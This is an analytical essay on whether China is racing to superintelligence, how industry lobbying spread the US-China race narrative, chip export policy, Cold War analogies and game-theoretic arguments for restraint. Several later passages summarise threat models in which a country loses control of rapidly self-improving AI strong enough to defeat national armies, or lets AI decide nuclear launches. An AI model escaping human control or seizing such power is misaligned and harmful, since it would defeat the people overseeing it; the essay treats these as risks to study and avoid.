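Many Chinese scientists expect a slower route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the IDAIS co-founder Andrew Yao both think that real AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. On this view, AGI would develop at the pace of robots and factories, and no company would suddenly gain an unbeatable lead. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, suspects that each country imagines AGI in the form that suits it. China has many robots and few advanced chips, while the United States has the reverse.

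The Wire China article's claim that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies" therefore looks too strong. It was already doubtful in 2025, given what Liang had said, and is harder to defend now. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke based their argument mostly on government policy, so the ambitions of private companies do not refute it.

### Lack of chips or lack of interest?

Low spending and a focus on adoption could mean that Chinese leaders don't want a race, or that American export controls have left China without the chips to run one. Some of the evidence for the Cambridge view supports the second explanation. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale would make no sense for them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's emphasis on other kinds of progress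 to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy.

Ferguson believes that the two superpowers are already racing and that only financial and physical limits hold them back. If he is right, Chinese restraint would disappear once Chinese factories could make enough good chips. On the Cambridge view, Beijing would use many of the extra chips to spread AI through the economy.

How China uses the chips it already has may help to decide between these explanations. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power, divided equally among five laboratories, and China has 20 units in all. If China also divides its units equally among five laboratories, each gets 4, compared with 20 for each American laboratory. If it gives all 20 to one laboratory, that laboratory equals any of its American rivals. A shortage therefore gives a government that is racing more reason to concentrate its chips,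 so the shortage alone does not easily explain why Beijing has not visibly done so.

Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying available foreign chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. This makes good sense if the government wanted to protect its own chipmakers and expected the competition to last for decades, but little sense if it expected the next two or three years to decide everything. In a decades-long competition, China would still be competing over technology, but it would not be sprinting to superintelligence.

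Chips may also matter less in future. Zhou Li says that the industry now sees electricity as a tighter limit on growth than chips, and that China's new computing centres in regions rich in renewable energy are among the places that stand to gain. If so, the coming years will be a better test of the Cambridge claim than the past few, because China's choices will depend less on its access to chips.

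None of this evidence could reveal a well-hidden programme. Beijing would not announce one in a Five-Year Plan, and the army or the security services could pay for work inside an ordinary company. A training effort on the American scale would be harder to hide because it would need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity. But outsiders who saw the data centres would still have to guess what they were being used for.

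### What changed in late 2026

In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, according to jacquesthibs, who also notes that some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The journal did not call for slowing down, and its articles do not necessarily reflect government policy.

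This undermines part of the original argument. Rendall and colleagues cite *The Most Dangerous Fiction* as predicting that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but at least some people close to China's leadership no longer do. A government that takes the danger seriously might decide to stay away from superintelligence, seek an agreement with Washington, or try to build it first.

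So far the official response points towards caution. Eleven days later, an article on *Qiushi*'s website described AI as a technology that improves itself rapidly and has a highly uncertain future. The article, which also didn't mention AGI, called on governments to keep AI under human control at all times while leaving industry reasonable room to experiment.

Outside the government, some Chinese writers now describe the contest much as Americans do. In the *South China Morning Post* in July, Laura Zhou (2026, *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*) reported on an academic who considers it a "knockout game" that China must not lose, and who warned that falling behind could weaken China's position over Taiwan. Zhou Li writes that every major country regards AI as a way to seize the commanding heights of future development. These people do not make policy, but their views make it less accurate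 to say that the race story comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, still concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race nor public behaviour suggesting that China is trying to get there first. The public evidence still best supports this view of the Chinese government. Several Chinese companies are racing to build AGI, though mostly as followers.

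### A gap of three months

Whatever China intends, its best models are close behind the leading ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores on benchmark tests to estimate that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity, six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

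Chinese models can look stronger on a single test than in the overall estimates. Zhou Li reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat every other model tested, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, on one test of finding software flaws. But both overall estimates may understate the gap, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

A small gap does not show that China is racing to superintelligence, because the same coding and reasoning abilities that would help build superintelligence also help sell software. A company that wanted only customers would have to keep up too. Following is also cheaper than leading, since the follower knows what is possible, can read published research and can train its models on the answers of better ones. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about six months behind by Raschka's measure, but we can't infer Amazon's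 strategic aims from that lag.

Even if China is not racing, planners in Washington have reasons to care about its AI capability. Intentions can change much faster than a country can build laboratories and train engineers. If Chinese leaders decided to race tomorrow, they would start close to the front, though with less computing power. In the Armstrong model, the leader cuts its precautions because a rival is near enough to overtake it. An American company unsure of its Chinese rivals' aims may behave as if they were trying to win.

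How much a three-month lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be if some measure of AI ability doubled at a steady rate.

| Time for ability to double | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

A three-month lead is ordinarily a modest commercial advantage, but it could become enormous in an intelligence explosion. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, so that the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless its advantage were immediately decisive.

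Close followers would matter even without a race, because once a company releases the weights of a model that is good at hacking, criminals can use it, whatever the company or its government wanted.

### Signs that a race had begun

The scientists of the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that the Germans were nowhere near one. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, then left the project and later helped found the Pugwash conferences. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a government could run an AGI project, notes evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in AI. To avoid a mistake like the one about Germany, it recommends tracking the electricity data centres use, the extent of chip smuggling, and the most important Chinese organisations and researchers.

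Those indicators measure capability better than intent. To conclude that China had begun to race, an observer would need to see it give up something else it wants. The following signs would count, though each could have another cause.

| Observation | Why it would suggest a race | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The state takes chips from commercial users and gives them to one or two laboratories | It would be sacrificing adoption, its declared priority | A military project of a different kind |
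| A Party or State Council document makes superintelligence a national goal with a date | Ministries and provinces would compete to meet it | Officials relabel work already under way |
| Data centres use far more electricity than sales of AI services can explain | Someone would be paying for training without expecting an early return | Local governments build too much |
| The leading companies stop releasing weights and publishing research | They would be giving up foreign users to protect a lead | They want to charge for their models |
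| Well-known researchers vanish from conferences and journals | The state would be hiding their work | The state fears that foreign companies will recruit them |

The last of these signs has a precedent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they must be working on a bomb. China's reported warning to leading AI researchers against visiting the United States is faintly similar. But Chinese laboratories still publish a great deal, and the government has good reasons to support open models. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mention the goodwill these models earn abroad and the advantage China gains when developers everywhere build on them.

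There is no public evidence of the first two signs, which would be the most telling, but either could appear quickly. A government could reassign chips within weeks, and foreign intelligence services might need months to confirm it. By then, a three-month gap could have closed.

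## Who spread the race story in Washington, and what did it change?

There is little public evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence, yet by 2025 many people in Washington took such a race for granted. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim attribute much of this belief to technology companies and investors, who pointed to China when they wanted contracts, subsidies or lighter regulation.

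### A paper, an article and a funder

Lu presented the research in Transformer in the spring of 2026. The full paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, is dated 28 April 2026 and has circulated as an unpublished manuscript. Rendall and colleagues cite it for their statement that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. Lu's article is a history that quotes what executives, investors and officials said about China and compares this with what they wanted from the government or stood to earn. This is a good way to find out who used the story, but a weaker way to find out whether it changed any decisions, because Lu does not compare the campaigns it describes with similar ones in which nobody mentioned China.

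Hashim, who co-wrote the paper, edits Transformer. Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. The disclosure matters because the foundation funded think tanks and fellowships that influenced President Biden's AI policy. Lu deserves credit for naming it among those who shaped a policy the article criticises. But the article describes the network around Biden mainly through its ideas about AGI, and the one around Trump mainly through its investments.

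### What the companies wanted and what they got

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He accepted that companies should get special consent for facial recognition, but warned that if the law held back American innovation in such areas, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the notes prepared for the hearing also included a reply to calls to break up Facebook, which was that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

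Congress passed no general privacy law, but it had already failed to pass one for years before China entered the debate. Illinois already had a law on biometric data, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under it. The government tried to break up Facebook but lost in court in 2025, partly because the judge found that the company faced real competition from TikTok, an app created by a Chinese company.

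Defence contractors wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI training-data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan.

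The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But Wang already had a receptive audience when the advertisement appeared. Scale AI had won a $249 million contract in 2022, a year before his testimony and three years before the advertisement, and Trump had already chosen Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI, as his science adviser.

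OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2017, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. The government did not provide the money, and OpenAI got its first billion from Microsoft in 2019.

OpenAI had more success in March 2025, when the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Its submission mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, relief from state laws and freedom to train on copyrighted work. The July plan favoured the first three. It did not address copyright, although Trump said at the launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article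 used to train their systems.

The order of events is a reason to be cautious about calling this successful lobbying. In January, two months before OpenAI wrote, Trump had already ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". OpenAI was repeating the government's own language, and so were others. Abiri also quotes Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's submission supported the effort to strengthen American dominance but also asked for government experts who could test powerful models.

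### Stopping rules in California and Washington

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most powerful AI models test them for safety before release. It would have been the first such requirement in the United States. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

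Newsom vetoed the bill, as its opponents wanted, but China may have had little to do with it. He said he objected because the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky. A year later, when China was no less of a competitor, he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The industry then tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters said the ban was necessary to beat China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice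 Department to challenge state AI laws that burden the industry. David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, helped shape the order, according to JBizNews' *Trump Pulls AI Oversight Order at the Last Minute*.

The clearest case of the race story affecting a decision came on 21 May 2026, when Trump called off an order that would have increased federal oversight of AI, hours before he was due to sign it. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he explained, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). Sacks, who had left his official post, had attended briefings on the order that week. He believes the United States is in a potentially existential race with China and that regulation would make it fall behind, according to a second Fortune article (2026).

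Trump made the decision and gave the race as his reason, and a known advocate of the race story had access to him at the time. His stated reason may not have been the real one, and he might have disliked the order anyway. Even so, this is much better evidence of the story's influence than a newspaper advertisement followed by a contract.

### The elections of 2026

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of a super PAC, Leading the Future, with about $100 million. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Fortune (2025). Its main aim was a single, light set of federal rules that would override state laws.

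A sister organisation, Build American AI, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for the same cause, Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The newsletter Obsolete quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who found that marketing agencies were also offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China's technological rise. An employee of the agency running the campaign said the goal was to shift public debate subtly. This is the most direct evidence that the industry paid people to spread the story, though the sponsors may also have believed it.

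A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go towards elections. The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to another candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

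By autumn, voters were angry about data centres and worried about their jobs. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. In the largest of those, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

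The result counts against the idea that the race story always works, though it does not show that voters rejected the argument about China, since Democrats won control of Congress that night and many Republicans lost for other reasons. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Lu it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything would get it done. The state-law ban was linked to China but received only one vote in the Senate.

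### One story, opposite chip policies

Under Biden, winning meant keeping advanced chips away from China. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt and including many people from the industry, called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. The following year Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, organised a simulation of an AI arms race in the White House Situation Room, covering trade wars, real wars and the possible arrival of AGI. Sullivan has acknowledged that it did not consider what would happen if a later government relaxed the export controls, according to a summary of The Verge's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*

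Trump's advisers were less convinced that AGI was near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the prospect as harmful, distracting and by then "effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. If no AI system is about to give its owner permanent dominance, the US has less reason to stop China from buying chips and more reason to sell them. For David Sacks, winning the race meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". In May 2025 he justified exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by citing the need to win the race, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. The administration later applied the same logic to China, and in January 2026 it began reviewing exports of H200-class chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) explains.

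Companies favoured the version of the story that suited their business. Nvidia, which sells chips, argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, wanted tighter controls. This is good evidence that interests influence how people tell the story, even if they sincerely believe it.

The race story could justify either selling chips or withholding them, so it cannot explain on its own why a government chose one or the other. That choice also depended on what officials believed about AGI and whose advice they took. The story may have kept them from considering other options. Both administrations judged chip policy by whether it would keep America ahead, and neither offered to trade chips for limits binding both countries.

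### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, focuses more on how people use the race to argue against rules at home than on whether the race is real. His paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race and can deal with the consequences afterwards. Abiri thinks this view fails even if national security is all that matters, because each of its three assumptions is false.

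One claim in the race story is that speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country that races would give up lasting protections for a temporary advantage. This argument is persuasive if AI improves at an ordinary pace. It won't persuade people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which even a brief lead could give a country a large advantage.

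The second assumption is that rules slow innovation. Abiri points out that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors, and cites research showing that environmental regulation has usually had small effects on competitiveness and has sometimes encouraged invention. However, carmakers had years to adapt to emissions standards, and a three-month delay would have mattered much less to them than it might to an AI company whose rival is three months behind.

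The last assumption is that a country with fewer rules is safer. Abiri answers that without oversight, AI would soon make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, later help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually lead companies to release AGI that nobody can control. Some remedies would work whoever built the AI. For example, if companies that make synthetic DNA have to screen their orders, they can stop a terrorist whether he is using a Chinese or an American model. Rules for American developers would not cover Chinese models, and if those are only months behind, a dangerous ability would soon be available anyway.

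The name "Regulation Sacrifice" also makes the opposing view sound more extreme than it often is. Altman told the Senate in 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and many companies ask for federal rules instead of state ones. The race story can also be an argument for rules. In a 2023 speech calling for American legislation, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI.

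Abiri sees a similar pattern in Beijing. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In 2023 the government dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks the government's lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. But the final rules kept security assessments and strict content controls, so China gave up less regulation than the phrase "mutually assured" suggests. Abiri also acknowledges that evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial.

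### Would Washington have acted anyway?

A company can profit from a belief and still hold it sincerely. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. Lu notes how lucrative the story proved for him, but someone who sincerely believed it would also invest that way. There is more reason to doubt Zuckerberg's sincerity. Two years before the Senate hearing, while Facebook was courting the Chinese government, he went jogging in Tiananmen Square.

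The head of the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, said that Chinese propagandists were trying to turn Americans against data centres. The claim serves Meta's interests, but it may be partly true. In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI then described a covert network from China that had joined the American debate about data centres. OpenAI has the same interest as Meta, but it also described the network as exploiting an existing dispute, and Americans had plenty of objections to data centres without foreign help.

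Security officials had their own reasons to restrict China. The Biden administration justified the October 2022 export controls mainly by the military uses of advanced computing, and issued them a month before ChatGPT's release. The chip industry objected strongly. In August, Nvidia had warned that an earlier restriction put about $400 million of sales at risk in a single quarter. Silicon Valley therefore seems unlikely to have talked Washington into the policy. Research by He and Heeks likewise traces the "AI cold war" story largely to state actors and pundits. Even Graylin, who disputes much of this story in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, grants that Washington's strategic concerns are genuine.

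*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked American values to unfettered AI development, and that several senators then took up the idea. The order in which they spoke is not much help in telling whether the senators learned the idea from the witnesses or were glad to hear an expert confirm what they already thought.

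Some of the most effective advocates of the chip controls came from the AI safety community, the network of researchers and donors who fear advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that people working on AI alignment first popularised the idea of computing power as a chokepoint. Jason Matheny, who helped prepare the controls, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published the Armstrong model of how racing leads to disaster. Open Philanthropy funded two of the think tanks Lu considers most influential, CSET and RAND. It also paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

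Most of these people had no chips or models to sell. They feared a reckless race and hoped a large American lead would leave time for caution. The AI Now Institute thinks they made matters worse, because describing AI as all-powerful encourages the belief that the United States must keep it from China. Both views make sense in the Armstrong model, where a larger lead lets the leader be more careful and greater enmity makes it less careful. If export controls double both the lead and the enmity, the two effects cancel out and safety does not improve.

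The race story has also made it more awkward to argue for cooperation. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in Washington in the spring of 2026 to call for international rules on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai the previous summer, a Chinese participant told Samm Sacks that the first line of the American action plan, about a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but critics of race talk have rarely been able to document how American rhetoric affects debate in China. The race story did not stop the two governments from considering talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Within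 days, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were weighing official discussions about AI and that Bessent would lead them.

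## Should the United States race anyway?

Technology companies have profited from talk of an AI race, but the argument for racing could still be right. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all the others, many Americans would want that country to be theirs. Some of the people who make this case best also worry about losing control of AI.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligence, made the case for racing in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, compressing decades of military progress into a few years. He illustrates the military effect with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology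 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in an intelligence explosion. He argues that nuclear weapons would not protect the loser, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and missile defences could stop any missiles it still managed to launch.

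In 2024 he rated China's models as at best equal to those of second-tier American laboratories, and he did not claim that China was already racing. But he expected "extraordinary efforts" from the Communist Party once it woke up to AGI, and he thought they could succeed. He argued that China could make adequate chips and steal algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. In ten years it had also added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He warned that a dictator with superintelligence might then rule permanently, because robot police would not mutiny and near-perfect lie detectors would expose dissidents.

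Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a gentler case that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. North (2025), a sceptical commentator, reproduces the main passages. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in return for their support. He hoped the democracies could turn this superiority into "a durable advantage". The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, writes that Amodei and RAND call this strategy the "entente", while others privately call it "crush China".

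In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan Project for AGI its first recommendation to Congress. It wanted the government to offer multi-year contracts to AI and data-centre companies and give their supplies the highest defence priority. A month later, Katzke and Futerman found that most of Washington still had the less ambitious aim of a general technological advantage over China.

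Together, these texts rest on four premises:

- A lead in superintelligence would be decisive.
- China would race whatever the United States did.
- A Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one.
- A lead would give the United States time to make AI safe.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Haydn Belfield warned against this reasoning two years before Aschenbrenner's essay. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), he feared that well-meaning AI researchers would convince themselves that a dangerous opponent might reach AGI first, and would push their own country to sprint for it. He thought the most likely case was an American project motivated by fear of a Chinese one. He and Christian Ruhl wrote a shorter version for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022). Both articles rely mainly on two episodes in which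 brilliant people were wrong about a rival.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, that urged President Roosevelt to support nuclear research. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and refugees from Hitler feared a German monopoly on the bomb. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a German one. His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The American army took charge of the Manhattan Project that summer, just as Germany, its supposed rival, dropped out. At its peak the project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

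The second episode began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik. American experts predicted that Moscow would soon have enough missiles to destroy most US bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, didn't join its generous pension scheme because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. The table also includes an earlier scare over bombers, which Belfield mentions more briefly.

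| Feared programme | What Americans expected | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | A German monopoly during the war | No serious programme |
| Soviet long-range bombers, 1954–57 | Hundreds | About 30 of the main type in 1956, and 93 ever built |
| Soviet ICBMs | Several hundred by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later | Four in 1961, against about 40 American ones |

The figure of four comes from Ellsberg's memoir. An official estimate from September 1961, since declassified, gives 10 to 25 launchers, still far below the forecasts. Ellsberg concluded that his colleagues had misjudged Soviet aims as well as missile numbers. Moscow could have built many more missiles in those years, when they would have been most useful for a first strike, but had chosen not to. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the overestimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles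 "like sausages".

Belfield suggests that the two sprints brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps ten years and ICBMs by about five. The first figure is probably too high, since British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and the Soviet Union started its own work during the war. But spies passed the American project's secrets to Moscow, which certainly helped the Soviet Union build the bomb it tested in 1949.

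### Rivals that really were racing

Belfield and Ruhl concede that the scientists were "surely right" to sprint in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. This is a large concession, because officials always have to act on what they know at the time. A commenter on Belfield's essay made the same point about hindsight. If there was a real chance that Hitler would get the bomb first, the United States could hardly wait for certainty.

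Another reader objected that Belfield had chosen cases that suited his argument and only briefly mentioned those that didn't. Belfield replied that he meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to show that people usually overestimate their rivals. His history is therefore a good reason to check whether China is racing, but weak evidence of whether it is.

Some rivals have been further ahead than Americans thought. US officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years after the war. The hydrogen bomb is a harder case for critics of racing. In 1949 several leading American scientists opposed developing one, partly in the hope that Moscow would hold back too, but Soviet physicists had been working on a design since 1948. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity,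 and would have carried on.

The history of biological weapons supports both sides of the argument. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the two countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield counts this as a mistaken race, because Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating. To the United States, it looks like proof that a rival may race whatever the United States does. But the United States lost little by stopping, since the Soviet programme never gave Soviet leaders a way to dominate a nuclear-armed country.

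AI also differs from the two main cases because China's laboratories are close behind. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl could cite American dominance in chips, talent and the most influential research, but China's best open models now trail the leading ones by about three months. Belfield and Ruhl also cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI. Her warning holds for secret military systems, but anyone can download and test China's open models. Washington is therefore less likely to misjudge China's capabilities than its intentions.

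Belfield defined a sprint to AGI as spending 0.4 per cent of American GDP on it, or about $84 billion a year. Microsoft's data-centre budget alone came close to that by 2025, so American companies were already sprinting without an appeal to the government like Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, and the Chinese government could see this. If it had been bound to race regardless, this would have been a good time to start, yet it has made no visible attempt to build superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner could answer that Party leaders had not yet recognised the importance of superintelligence, and the warnings in *Qiushi* in November 2026 suggest that some people around them now do.

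### What follows if a lead is decisive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing defeats itself. They accept the main assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They then consider how a rival would act under those assumptions.

If the United States were about to gain the power to disarm China, China would have a strong reason to stop it before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks, or bomb data centres and chip factories, and gamble that a limited attack would not bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for an American project to avoid this danger:

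- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The project might stay secret. But it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, which other countries would notice.
- China might think it could win. But it would think so only if the contest were close, and a close contest would leave the Americans no time for safety.

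Good security wouldn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies could steal the results, the American lead would disappear, and if they could not, China would have more reason to attack. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous", at least in the beginning.

A second danger is that a country racing for a decisive advantage could lose control of its own AI. Such an advantage would probably require AI to improve very fast, because rivals could keep up with slow progress or intervene in time. But AI would be hardest to control when it is improving that fast, because safety methods that worked on one system might fail on a much stronger one a few weeks later. If the country lost control of a system strong enough to defeat the armies of the great powers, that system could defeat its army too.

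Rendall and colleagues, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States could lose the race, that racing could start a war, and that people could lose control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a country would attack its rival's project. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, leaders might accept a risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

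Rendall and colleagues also describe how a race could lead to war without anyone planning it. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. A country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might let AI decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Governments would struggle to measure each other's AI, so both sides might expect to win. Many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which the two countries could already fight over.

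On loss of control, the paper adds the problem of the unilateralist's curse. If several teams decide separately whether a system is safe to build, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Suppose five teams each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that a disastrous system is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

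### How much trust would restraint need?

Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain an unbeatable advantage by breaking it. He is describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the two countries instead face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if the other did, and would race only out of fear that the other was racing.

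They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the country that holds back. That must be a slip, since restraint would then always be best and there would be no dilemma.) Suppose that one country thinks the other will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better if

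10p > 1 + p, which simplifies to p > 1/9.

A country would therefore need to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival would cooperate, and inspectors would not have to catch every violation.

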